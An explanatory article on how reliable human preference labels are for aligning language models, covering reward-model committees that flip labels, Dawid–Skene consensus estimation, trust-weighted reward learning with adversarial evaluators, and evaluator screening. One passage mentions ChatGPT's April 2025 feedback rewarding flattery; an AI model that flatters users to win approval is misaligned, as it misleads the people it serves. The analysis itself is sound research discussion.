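Reward models can substitute for trusted labels and are cheap enough to run on every comparison in a dataset. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) did this with Anthropic-HH, a widely used 2022 dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper took eight of the best reward models on RewardBench, a public ranking, and counted how many agreed with each human label.

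| Reward models agreeing | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 37.07% |

Over 25% of the labels had low or no agreement. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The recorded preference was for an answer that suggested talking with the dog to find out what it needs over one that suggested a large bed and toys, and none of the eight models agreed with it.

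To explain the disagreements, Yeh and colleagues had three new annotators judge 40 comparisons from each of the four groups and give reasons for their choices. Unlike the original evaluators, these annotators could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". When all eight models and a majority of the new annotators opposed a label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mislabelling. The rest involved matters of taste, different criteria, or two bad answers. When the annotators disagreed among themselves, the cause was a plain mistake in only 2% of cases and mostly a difference in taste, criteria or strictness.

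The researchers turned this into a cleaning rule. They flipped every label that all eight models opposed. In the harmlessness half of the dataset, they removed labels that only one to three models supported, since the annotators often found both answers bad there. They kept the rest to preserve real differences of opinion. With GPT-4o as the judge, a Llama-3-8B model trained on the cleaned data beat or tied one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts.

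But the reward models are also trained on people's judgements. Suppose the evaluators and the data used to train the eight models share a preference for long answers. All eight models then agree with a label that favours a long, wrong answer, and the cleaning rule keeps it. If a careful evaluator chooses the short, correct answer instead, no model agrees and the rule reverses the label. Using eight models helps only with mistakes they do not share. If each were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would reject a correct label about three times in a million. Models trained on similar data can all reject it for the same reason.

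The evaluation is also circular. Yeh and colleagues report that a model trained on the original labels predicted 72% of the preferences in its test set, while a model trained on the cleaned labels predicted 83% of those in its own test set. Reversing and removing labels that conflict with reward models' predictions makes the resulting labels easier for another model to predict, whether or not they are more accurate. The win rate has a similar weakness, since GPT-4o was itself trained on human feedback. The best evidence that the committee found real mistakes comes from the three annotators, who gave reasons that a reader can check. But they looked at only 160 comparisons, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may differ from true human preferences.

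*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, faces the same difficulty. No ground truth exists for the quality of preference labels, so it scores each cleaning method by the behaviour of the models trained on the cleaned data. This tests what developers care about, but someone or something must still judge the behaviour. The paper proposes a future benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

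A committee of reward models falls between the columns of the table because it is outside the dataset but may share its mistakes. It is a good way to choose which labels people should recheck, as Yeh and colleagues also recommend. Reversing labels based on the committee's output alone is harder to justify.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose an evaluator is right 95% of the time on style and 50% on medicine. If a fifth of the items are medical, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. A common rule for combining independent votes weights each person by the logarithm of their odds of being right, which gives this evaluator a weight of 1.82. Two colleagues who are each right 70% of the time on every subject get 0.85 each, or 1.69 together. On a medical question, the first evaluator is guessing but still outvotes both of them. Excluding that evaluator would solve the problem but lose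 the best style labels in the dataset.

CleanRM's flip rates vary by item, so they could reflect that medical labels are less reliable. But they do not vary by person, so a doctor's label would get the same correction as anyone else's on the same item. This case needs a trust weight for each evaluator on each subject. Hosseini and colleagues mention two attempts at this. Czempin and colleagues learn expertise that depends on context, using a trusted validation set and assuming that nobody is adversarial. Daniels and colleagues use such expertise in training but specify it in advance, leaving how to estimate it as a separate problem. These weights are hard to estimate in practice because there is little evidence on each subject. A set of 20 test questions, enough for a rough overall accuracy, would include only about four on medicine.

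In the second case, 80% of evaluators tell the same lie. None of the false labels looks odd, because they agree with each other and with any model trained on them. Sample selection would drop the honest 20%. The robust loss with f = 0.2 is worse than no correction, because it treats the 80% share for the wrong answer as a unanimous preference obscured by random flips, and pushes the predicted preference for that answer towards 100%.

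Judging sources instead of single labels does not help if the sources are judged only against other labels. In a simulation by Ghasemi and Crowley, 80% of evaluators praised a worthless square on a grid, and a program trained on their scores learned to go there. This happened with both the average score and the median, which resists outliers only while they are a minority. In a separate simulation with the same share of biased evaluators, Dawid–Skene did no better than the plain average. An outside standard can help at either level, through axiom audits of the evaluators or clean labels for the items. The clean labels must include items that the evaluators lie about. CleanRM's formula also requires the two error rates, μ and ν, to add up to less than 1, but they add up to 1.6 if 80% of good answers get bad ratings and 80% of bad answers get good ones.

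In the third case, a user leaves one thumbs-up and never returns. Suppose half of all users are careful and right 90% of the time, while the other half click at random. If the one rating is right, the chance that this user is careful rises only from 50% to 64%, and the user leaves no more ratings to apply that estimate to. Filtering out individual users is therefore useless here, although such feedback is plentiful. Pan and colleagues chose to use ratings of single answers partly because products collect likes and clicks naturally, while few users will stop to compare several responses.

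A developer could give all such users a single trust weight, as if they were one source. For ChatGPT's ratings in April 2025, a low weight would have reduced the reward for flattery, but it would also have weakened the thumbs-down on answers that were simply bad. Item-level correction can be more selective. Suppose clean ratings show that users approve all the good flattering answers and 80% of the bad ones, so that μ = 0 and ν = 0.8. CleanRM's formula then turns a thumbs-up on a flattering answer into 1 and a thumbs-down into −4. If a bad flattering answer gets eight thumbs-up and two thumbs-down, the corrected ratings add up to zero, which is the correct rating, and the developer doesn't need to identify the users.

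## Estimating reliability from agreement between evaluators

A *consensus method* estimates each evaluator's reliability from the pattern of agreement among all of them, without needing trusted labels. The best-known one comes from medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things, and nobody has the true record to check them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each doctor's error rates without that record.

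### Dawid and Skene's method

The method describes each evaluator by a *confusion matrix*, whose entry C_tk is the probability that the evaluator gives label k when the correct label is t. If the possible labels are "first answer better" and "second answer better", the matrix has two rows and two columns. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Someone who clicks on the first answer 90% of the time without reading has (0.9, 0.1) in both rows.

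Dawid and Skene did not know the right answers or the evaluators' confusion matrices, so they estimated both with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess at the right answers and uses them to estimate the matrices by counting. It then uses the matrices to work out the probable right answers, and repeats the two steps.

1. *Expectation step.* Keep the matrices fixed and calculate, for each item i, the probability γ_it that its right answer is t. Here π_t is the share of items whose right answer is t, and y_ij is evaluator j's label on item i:

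$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

2. *Maximisation step.* Keep these probabilities fixed and recount each evaluator's labels, with every item counting towards each possible right answer in proportion to its probability:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_{it}$$

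The sums for C run over the items that evaluator j labelled, and N is the number of items. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose one evaluator with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers answer A, two evaluators, each with an accuracy of 0.6, prefer answer B, and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. If A is better, the first evaluator is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability of these labels is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance that A is better is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, even though most of the evaluators prefer B. B would be more likely to be better only if at least six evaluators with an accuracy of 0.6 preferred it.

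In the maximisation step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct label for the first evaluator and 0.2 for each of the others.

But the accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 have to be estimated. A common starting point is to treat the majority vote as the right answer. If these three evaluators label a very large number of items, the first one agrees with the majority 82% of the time and the other two 76%. With those starting values, the method at first gives the lone evaluator only a 31% chance of being right on the disputed item. The next rounds raise this to 41%, 45%, 48% and 50%, and later rounds slowly bring it towards 80%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure way" to find the best-fitting values.

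Each round improves the fit, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes several remedies, including using a different algorithm to find a better starting point.

An evaluator's full confusion matrix is more informative than their accuracy alone. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter) shows that a label from someone who clicks without reading cancels out of the expectation step, because that label is equally probable whatever the right answer is. A biased evaluator can still be very useful. If an evaluator flags 99% of harmful outputs but also half of the harmless ones, a flag only roughly doubles the odds that an output is harmful, but the absence of a flag multiplies the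 odds that it is harmless by 50.

Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the senses of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels for each occurrence. For most occurrences, the method gave one sense a high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdsourced labels also cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' labels. However, the probabilities are only as accurate as the model's assumptions.

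### How agreement can reveal accuracy

We can tell which evaluators are accurate from their agreement alone. Let c be an evaluator's accuracy minus their error rate, so an accuracy of 0.9 gives c = 0.8, an accuracy of 0.6 gives c = 0.2, and guessing gives c = 0. In the simplest case, if two evaluators make mistakes independently, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement equals the product of their c values.

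In the example, the first evaluator agrees with each of the others on 58% of items and disagrees on 42%, a difference of 0.16. The other two agree with each other on 52%, a difference of 0.04. All these numbers are visible without any right answers, and they are enough to calculate the first evaluator's c:

$$c_1^2 = \frac{(c_1c_2)(c_1c_3)}{c_2c_3} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

The square roots of 0.64 are 0.8, which is correct here, and −0.8. The agreement rates would be exactly the same if the three accuracies were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, in which case every label would be more likely wrong than right. We can't tell from the labels which solution is correct, and every method below has the same problem.

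### From right answers to preferences

Dawid and Skene's method treats each item separately. If 200 answers appear in various comparisons, it does not use the fact that A beat B and B beat C when it estimates whether A beats C. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined evaluator reliability with the Bradley–Terry model to rank items such as documents and images. In their model, known as Crowd-BT, evaluator k reports the preference that the scores imply with probability q_k and the opposite with probability 1 − q_k:

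$$P_k(i \text{ preferred to } j) = q_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

When two items' scores differ by 1, an evaluator with q = 0.9 picks the higher-scoring item 68% of the time, one with q = 0.5 picks it 50% of the time, and one with q = 0.1 picks it 32% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to setting q = 0.95 for every evaluator in this formula. Chen and colleagues estimate the scores and the q values together.

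In Crowd-BT, an unreliable evaluator makes mistakes even on the easiest pairs. With q = 0.9, the chance of a correct choice never exceeds 90%, however large the gap between the scores. This model suits people who sometimes press the wrong button. The multiplier β that Liu and colleagues describe is a better fit for people who see differences less sharply, because it makes mistakes rare when one answer is plainly better.

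### Trust that can turn negative

Hosseini and colleagues take this second approach in TriTrust-PBRL, where PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning. Crowd-BT gives a score to each item in a fixed list, whereas TriTrust-PBRL trains a reward model R that can also score new behaviour. Each evaluator has a trust value α_k, and the method learns it along with R:

$$P_k(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i - R_j)\big)$$

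If α_k is positive, the reward model follows the evaluator's labels, and if α_k is near zero, the labels have little effect. If α_k is negative, the method inverts the labels instead of discarding them, so a label for behaviour i raises the score of behaviour j.

The direction in which trust moves follows from the loss. Take a pair in which the current reward model scores one behaviour higher by a gap Δ. The loss is −log σ(α_kΔ) if the evaluator chose that behaviour and −log σ(−α_kΔ) if not. Training moves α_k in the direction that lowers the loss, so each label changes it in proportion to

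$$\Delta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\alpha_k\Delta)\big) \ \text{ after agreement}, \qquad -\Delta\,\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta) \ \text{ after disagreement}$$

If the evaluator agrees with the reward model with probability p, the average change in trust α_k is proportional to Δ(p − σ(α_kΔ)). On average, trust rises when the evaluator agrees more often than the formula predicts, falls when they agree less often, and stays the same when σ(α_kΔ) = p. At a gap of Δ = 2, trust levels off at α_k = 1.1 for an evaluator who agrees 90% of the time, at 0 for one who agrees half the time, and at −1.1 for one who agrees 10% of the time.

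This calculation treats the reward model as fixed, but in training the reward model and the trust values change together, and each batch of labels is small. Hosseini and colleagues therefore don't claim that trust must settle at these values. To make training more stable, they compress the trust values and divide them by the largest, which keeps them between −1 and 1 and makes them all equal to 1 at the start. They then reduce the influence of evaluators whose trust is near zero by more than the formula alone would.

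The calculation uses agreement with the current reward model as p because R* is unavailable. If the reward model has learned the opposite of R*, reliable evaluators will disagree with it and lose trust, while adversarial evaluators will gain trust.

### Two solutions that fit equally well

The formula depends only on the product of trust and reward gap, and reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged:

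$$\alpha_k\,(R_i - R_j) = (-\alpha_k)\,\big((-R_i) - (-R_j)\big)$$

Suppose three evaluators have a trust of 1, a fourth has −1, and one behaviour scores 2 points higher than another. The formula predicts that the first three evaluators choose the higher-scoring behaviour 88% of the time and the fourth chooses it 12% of the time. Reversing the sign of every trust value and every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Both versions fit any dataset equally well, so more labels can't distinguish them, but a robot trained on the reversed scores learns to do the task as badly as possible.

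Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the evaluators' comparisons overlap enough, this reversal is the only ambiguity that matters. (Adding a constant to all the scores also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it doesn't affect training.) To select a version, they rely on how training begins. All scores start at zero and every evaluator starts with the same trust, so the first labels all affect the scores equally. If three evaluators favour the better behaviour and one favours the worse, the combined effect moves the scores in the right direction. The reward model's predictions then begin to match the three evaluators' labels, so their trust stays high and the fourth's turns negative. With one reliable evaluator and three adversarial ones, the same process leads to the reversed version.

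This is the *reliable-majority condition*, though it doesn't require most evaluators to be reliable. Evaluators who choose at random favor neither option on average, so two reliable evaluators and one adversary satisfy the condition even if seven others choose at random.

In a simulation with a known R*, Hosseini and colleagues trained the method 200 times on each of three groups of four evaluators. They compared the zero start with starting the reward model from large random scores, and counted how often the learned scores had a correlation above 0.5 with R*.

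| Evaluators | Correct, zero start | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Large random initial scores give the reward model a bias before it receives any labels, and evaluators gain trust by agreeing with that bias. Hosseini and colleagues say the direction of the bias is arbitrary, which would explain a success rate of about 50%, but not one of 18%. The way a neural network is initialised can therefore make a method fail even when most evaluators are reliable. Small random initial scores, including scores of roughly the size an ordinary network begins with, still gave the correct version at least 92% of the time when reliable evaluators were in the majority.

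A further test covered every possible mix of reliable, random and adversarial evaluators in a group of ten. With the zero start, the method found the correct version about 99% of the time when reliable evaluators outnumbered adversarial ones. When the two were tied, it was about equally likely to find the correct version or the reversed one, and when adversarial evaluators outnumbered reliable ones, it found the reversed version.

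Inversion also requires a consistent adversary. When the fourth evaluator opposed R* more weakly, trust was negative but closer to zero. When this evaluator deliberately gave the wrong answer half the time and behaved reliably otherwise, trust settled near zero. When it did so a quarter of the time, trust was slightly positive because most of the labels were still useful.

### Results on simulated robots

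The main experiments used four simulated robot tasks. Simulated evaluators chose by the formula above, using R* and a fixed trust of 1 (reliable), 0 (random) or −1 (adversarial). Three of the tasks had four evaluators each, one of them unreliable, and no two labelled the same pair. The baselines were PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally, and the single-comparison methods RIME and MCP. A fifth robot trained directly on R* showed what was achievable.

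When one of the four evaluators was adversarial, TriTrust-PBRL swept an object into a target in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for the robot trained on R*. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, while RIME, the best of the others, scored at most 570. PEBBLE also did much worse at opening a door. When the fourth evaluator was random instead of adversarial, all the methods learned and the differences were smaller.

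The fourth task, walking, had five evaluators. With 500 comparisons, two reliable evaluators, two random ones and one adversary produced a score of 533. Replacing the adversary with a third random evaluator reduced the score to 263. The adversary was more useful because the method could invert an adversary's labels but could learn nothing from random ones. With few comparisons, this advantage appeared in three of the four pairs of groups that differed in this way. It averaged 98 points at 500 comparisons and had disappeared by 3,000.

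Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP are not designed for evaluators who are consistently wrong, so a comparison with another method that estimates each evaluator's reliability is fairer. They made this comparison by replacing signed trust with the Crowd-BT formula in the same reward model. Crowd-BT could represent the same three types of evaluator, but it learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for signed trust, and fell to about 700 near the end. The comparison covered only one task and one mix of evaluators.

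The simulated evaluators also fit the method unusually well, since they made their choices by the same formula it uses. Real biases are rarely simple reversals. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, an evaluator who always picks it is right more often than not and would get a small positive trust value. Because the method assigns each evaluator only one trust value, it would give this evaluator's choices the same positive weight on every pair, including the 40% where the shorter answer is better.

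If the fourth evaluator honestly wants something different from the other three, inverting the fourth evaluator's labels trains the model against that person's wishes, which is worse than ignoring the labels.

### Weighting language-model training by agreement

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to language models and real annotators. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), begins with the two alternating steps, using three possible labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie). It chooses the most probable right answer for each comparison and drops the comparison if that answer is a tie. Each evaluator's reliability score q_j is the average of the diagonal entries of their confusion matrix, which is their accuracy averaged over the three possible right answers.

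RGPO then measures how much the evaluators disagreed on each comparison. It sets aside votes for a tie and adds up the reliability scores on each side, giving shares P_A and P_B that sum to 1. From these it calculates a consistency s, based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when the shares are equal:

$$s = 1 + P_A \log_2 P_A + P_B \log_2 P_B, \qquad \tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

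The training loss is the ordinary DPO loss for each comparison multiplied by s̃. Huang and colleagues use λ = 1. With five equally reliable evaluators, this gives a weight of 0.88 to a 5–0 vote, 0.64 to a 4–1 vote, and 0.51 to a 3–2 vote. The weighting therefore reduces the influence of disputed comparisons only fairly mildly, since an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

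The two parts of the method can conflict. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first part selects the lone evaluator's choice. If the reliability scores equal these accuracies, the second part gives that evaluator 0.9/2.1 = 43% of the total and treats the comparison as almost evenly split, with a weight of 0.51. RGPO therefore trains on the lone evaluator's choice, but less strongly than on a choice most evaluators supported.

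Huang and colleagues used the disagreements already present in two datasets rather than adding artificial noise. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with about four labels each, from 227 annotators. They also used 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They trained two small language models with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and processed the labels with either a plain vote or RGPO. The table shows the percentage of answers that beat those of an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. Before this training, Llama-3-8B won 36.9% and Qwen2.5-7B won 74.4%.

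| Dataset and method | Llama, plain vote | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, plain vote | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1 | 37.6 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0 | 36.7 | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1 | 26.1 | 56.7 | 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0 | 41.8 | 76.4 | 78.5 |

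Counting two further measures from a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin. It did worse in the other four, all with Qwen. The largest gains came with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where training on a plain vote had made both models much worse. RGPO reversed part of this decline, but on Arena-Hard both models still did worse than with no preference training.

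Huang and colleagues removed each part of RGPO in turn when training the Llama model on MultiPref with DPO. The full method had a 46.6% win rate on Arena-Hard. The rate fell to 45.4% without the consistency weights and to 42.5% without the reliability estimates, slightly below the 43.7% of the plain vote. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reliability estimates, which use Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, and the weights did not help on their own.

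Even that benefit may not come from knowing who is reliable. On MultiPref, RGPO classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for the plain vote, so it trained on 19% fewer comparisons. (Training was also 19% faster, which Huang and colleagues credit partly to the weighting, though the smaller dataset would explain it.) Perhaps any method that dropped the most disputed comparisons would have done as well. Huang and colleagues also tested dropping labels that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses, which won 45.2%, but this removed only 4% of the labels, too few for a direct comparison with RGPO.

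HelpSteer2 provides even weaker evidence about individual annotators, because the dataset doesn't record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues instead grouped labels by their position in the list, treating all the first labels as one annotator's, all the second labels as another's, and so on. Scores for these six stand-ins ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but they can't be used to decide which person to keep.

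### What has to be true for consensus to work

Consensus methods assume that evaluators make their mistakes independently given the right answer, that evaluators who do better than chance outweigh those who do worse, and that the evaluators' work overlaps enough to compare them. If all three assumptions hold, only the right answer could make evaluators agree more than chance would predict, so agreement measures how accurate each evaluator is.

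The first premise fails whenever evaluators share a bias. For example, two evaluators might always pick the longer answer, while a third reads carefully and is right 80% of the time. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, the first two agree with each other every time and with the third 56% of the time. The formula for c then gives the first two an accuracy of 100% and the third 56%. Their true accuracies are 60% and 80%, so the method ranks them in the wrong order. Evaluators can also make the same mistakes because some items are hard. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of news texts in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

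One reply is to model each item's difficulty as well as each evaluator's ability. The GLAD model, which Jin and colleagues describe, sets the probability of a correct label at σ(e/exp(d)) for an evaluator with ability e and an item with difficulty d. An evaluator with e = 2 is right 88% of the time when d = 0 and 62% of the time when d = 1.39. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds effects for guessing and for how well an item separates good raters from bad ones. These models handle items that are hard for everyone. In GLAD, however, an evaluator with positive ability always has at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the item, so the model can't represent an item that fools most competent people, such as a persuasive wrong answer.

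The data can at least show when the premise of independent errors is false. If four evaluators make independent errors, their pairwise agreement scores satisfy c₁c₂ × c₃c₄ = c₁c₃ × c₂c₄. Adding a second careful evaluator to the example, also right 80% of the time, makes the first product 1 × 0.36 = 0.36 and the second 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.014. The mismatch proves that some of the four share errors, but not which ones. The same numbers would appear if length were the right standard and the two careful evaluators shared a mistake.

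Evaluators can do worse than chance without malice. The usual defence of the second premise, that few people give wrong answers on purpose, is reasonable but doesn't address this. Passonneau and Carpenter accept that the method can't separate "the truth from the lies" if too many annotators are adversarial, but they found no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset they had collected. Yet the honest evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task ended up wrong 58.5% of the time. If three such people made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right only 37% of the time, less often than any one of them, and a consensus method would estimate that all three were better than chance. Dawid–Skene likewise offered no protection in Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation, where 80% of evaluators shared a bias.

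A few questions with known answers are a much better defence, because they only have to distinguish between two possibilities. If the method estimates an evaluator's accuracy at 0.9, the true accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. One correct answer to a question with a known answer raises the odds of 0.9 over 0.1 ninefold. Hosseini and colleagues likewise suggest using outside anchors to fix the direction of the reward. A few known answers are enough if the error is a complete reversal. If evaluators are reliable on most subjects but fooled on one, the known answers have to include that subject.

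Measuring agreement requires several people to label the same comparisons, and whether a developer can arrange this depends mostly on budget. Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, so agreement on those can't be measured. Even when evaluators' work overlaps, estimating one person's reliability takes many labels. Someone who gets 16 of 20 questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%, even when the right answers are known, and a consensus method adds uncertainty because it has to estimate those answers too. Huang and colleagues found that most MultiPref annotators with reliability scores below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons, so excluding everyone below 0.4 would mostly have removed people because they had done little labelling.

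For evaluators who have labelled few items, Jin and colleagues describe models that group people with similar habits and pull each person's estimates towards those of the group. TriTrust-PBRL worked in robot experiments even though no two evaluators labelled the same pair, but its proof doesn't cover that situation. If evaluator 1 labels only chemistry and evaluator 2 only law, a model could reverse evaluator 2's trust value and all the law scores, leave chemistry unchanged, and still fit every label. Using one reward model for everything prevents this in practice, because whatever it learns from evaluator 1's pairs also changes its scores on evaluator 2's. That link is strong when both evaluators watch the same simulated robot walk, but it may be very weak between chemistry and law, so giving both evaluators a small set of common questions would be safer.

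## Selecting evaluators before they label

Consensus methods can only be used once evaluators have labelled something. Before that, a developer can check a candidate's credentials, set an exam, or assign trial comparisons and count how often the candidate's choices match those of the developer's own staff. Trial comparisons most closely resemble the job, because judging answers is a different skill from passing exams. But they need an answer key, and the staff who write it may be biased.

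### Trial tasks scored against the developer's staff

When Ouyang and colleagues hired evaluators for InstructGPT, they screened candidates in four ways:

- Candidates flagged sensitive content in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labelled. The cutoff was 75% agreement with the researchers.
- Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, again with a cutoff of 75% agreement.
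- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 7. The cutoff was an average of 6.
- Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used this question to build a team with broad coverage.

The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. On a short test, a strict cutoff would let some weak candidates through and reject some good ones. Suppose the ranking test has 20 comparisons and the pass mark is 15. A candidate who agrees with the researchers 60% of the time in the long run still has a 13% chance of passing, and one who agrees 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing. If half of the applicants are of each kind, 86% of those who pass will be from the 80% group.

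A cutoff of 75% may also be stricter than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues mention that researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. The tasks differ, but if the InstructGPT researchers agreed about as often, a candidate who judged as well as they did could easily have failed.

This kind of test measures how often candidates agree with the staff, which is the same as accuracy only if the staff are right. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had led evaluators to favour hedged answers. If the researchers who wrote the answer key shared that preference, candidates who liked hedging would have scored better, and screening would have strengthened the bias.

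Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of evaluators from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to check whether InstructGPT's popularity depended on who judged it. The unscreened evaluators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones, so there is no sign that screening made the labels more consistent. This doesn't prove that screening was useless, because people weren't assigned to the groups at random. Much of the screening test was also about sensitive content, and an overall agreement rate would hardly reflect an improvement there.

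Anthropic did less screening for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). It spot-checked how well crowd workers wrote but did not filter them by agreement. When it measured agreement afterwards, the workers matched its researchers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These workers produced the Anthropic-HH dataset, in which Yeh and colleagues later found that over a quarter of the labels agreed with few or none of eight reward models. The light screening may have contributed to this, and so may the task itself, since Anthropic largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

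*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato, Wray and Russell, 2026) puts disagreement between annotators and researchers at 23% to 37% across these two projects and the earlier one on summaries. Even a careful developer should therefore expect evaluators to contradict its staff on about a quarter of comparisons.

### Credentials

Developers now often hire specialists as evaluators. Pota interviewed some of these specialists for *Expertise as Proxy* and found that model developers and labour platforms define an "expert" as someone with a master's degree or PhD in a relevant field. According to Pota, the platforms' process for assigning these credentials is opaque, so outsiders can't tell what anyone checked before calling an evaluator an expert. Pota also argues that calling evaluators experts makes their answers look like established truth in fields such as the humanities,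 where specialists don't agree on one answer.

Specialists can disagree badly even when their credentials are genuine. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had written to invented messages from users in distress. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and practising on examples, then separately rated every answer on eight criteria, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

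The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between the raters or noise. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the eight criteria and was 0.269 overall. They disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers to people with ADHD.

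Agreement was lowest on whether the model had been clear about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, and explained in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high mark. Another thought it enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the answers this lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave 96% a 2. If a developer had used the lenient psychiatrist's ratings as the answer key for a trial task on this criterion, the strict one would almost certainly have failed, despite having the same qualification.

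Part of this disagreement would not affect preference training. The intraclass correlation is lower when some raters are stricter than others, but a fixed difference in strictness cancels out when each evaluator compares two answers. Comparisons would not remove all of the disagreement, because an evaluator who gives nearly every answer the same mark on a criterion provides little information about which of two answers is better on it, while another evaluator may see a clear difference.

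The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how often specialists disagree this much. Jafari and colleagues present it as proof that such disagreement can happen. It shows that a certificate and a training session don't guarantee consistent labels, so a developer has to measure agreement to find out whether the labels are consistent.

Citing a 2023 review by Casper and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues write that most major RLHF papers leave agreement statistics out of their methodology sections. They give no count, so it is unclear how common the omission is or whether it has become rarer since 2023. The papers on InstructGPT and on Anthropic's assistant did publish agreement rates, so outsiders can judge how their screening turned out.

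### A general test of reasoning

A developer could also look for people who reason well, regardless of what they know. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) recommend pre-screening evaluators. Their evidence is an experiment with ten university graduates, whom they grouped by score on a 20-question rationality test. The participants then judged whether GPT-4 had correctly answered 25 other multiple-choice rationality questions, and later judged the same answers again.

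| Group | Judgements repeated in the second round | "Bias deviation" |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on the rationality test | 92% | 0.08 |
| Low scores on the rationality test | 45% | 0.34 |

*Bias deviation* is the average difference between a participant's judgement and an expert's. Because each judgement is 0 or 1, this is an error rate, so the high-scoring group agreed with the expert 92% of the time and the low-scoring group 66%. A participant who flipped a coin would have a bias deviation of 0.5 without being biased in any direction.

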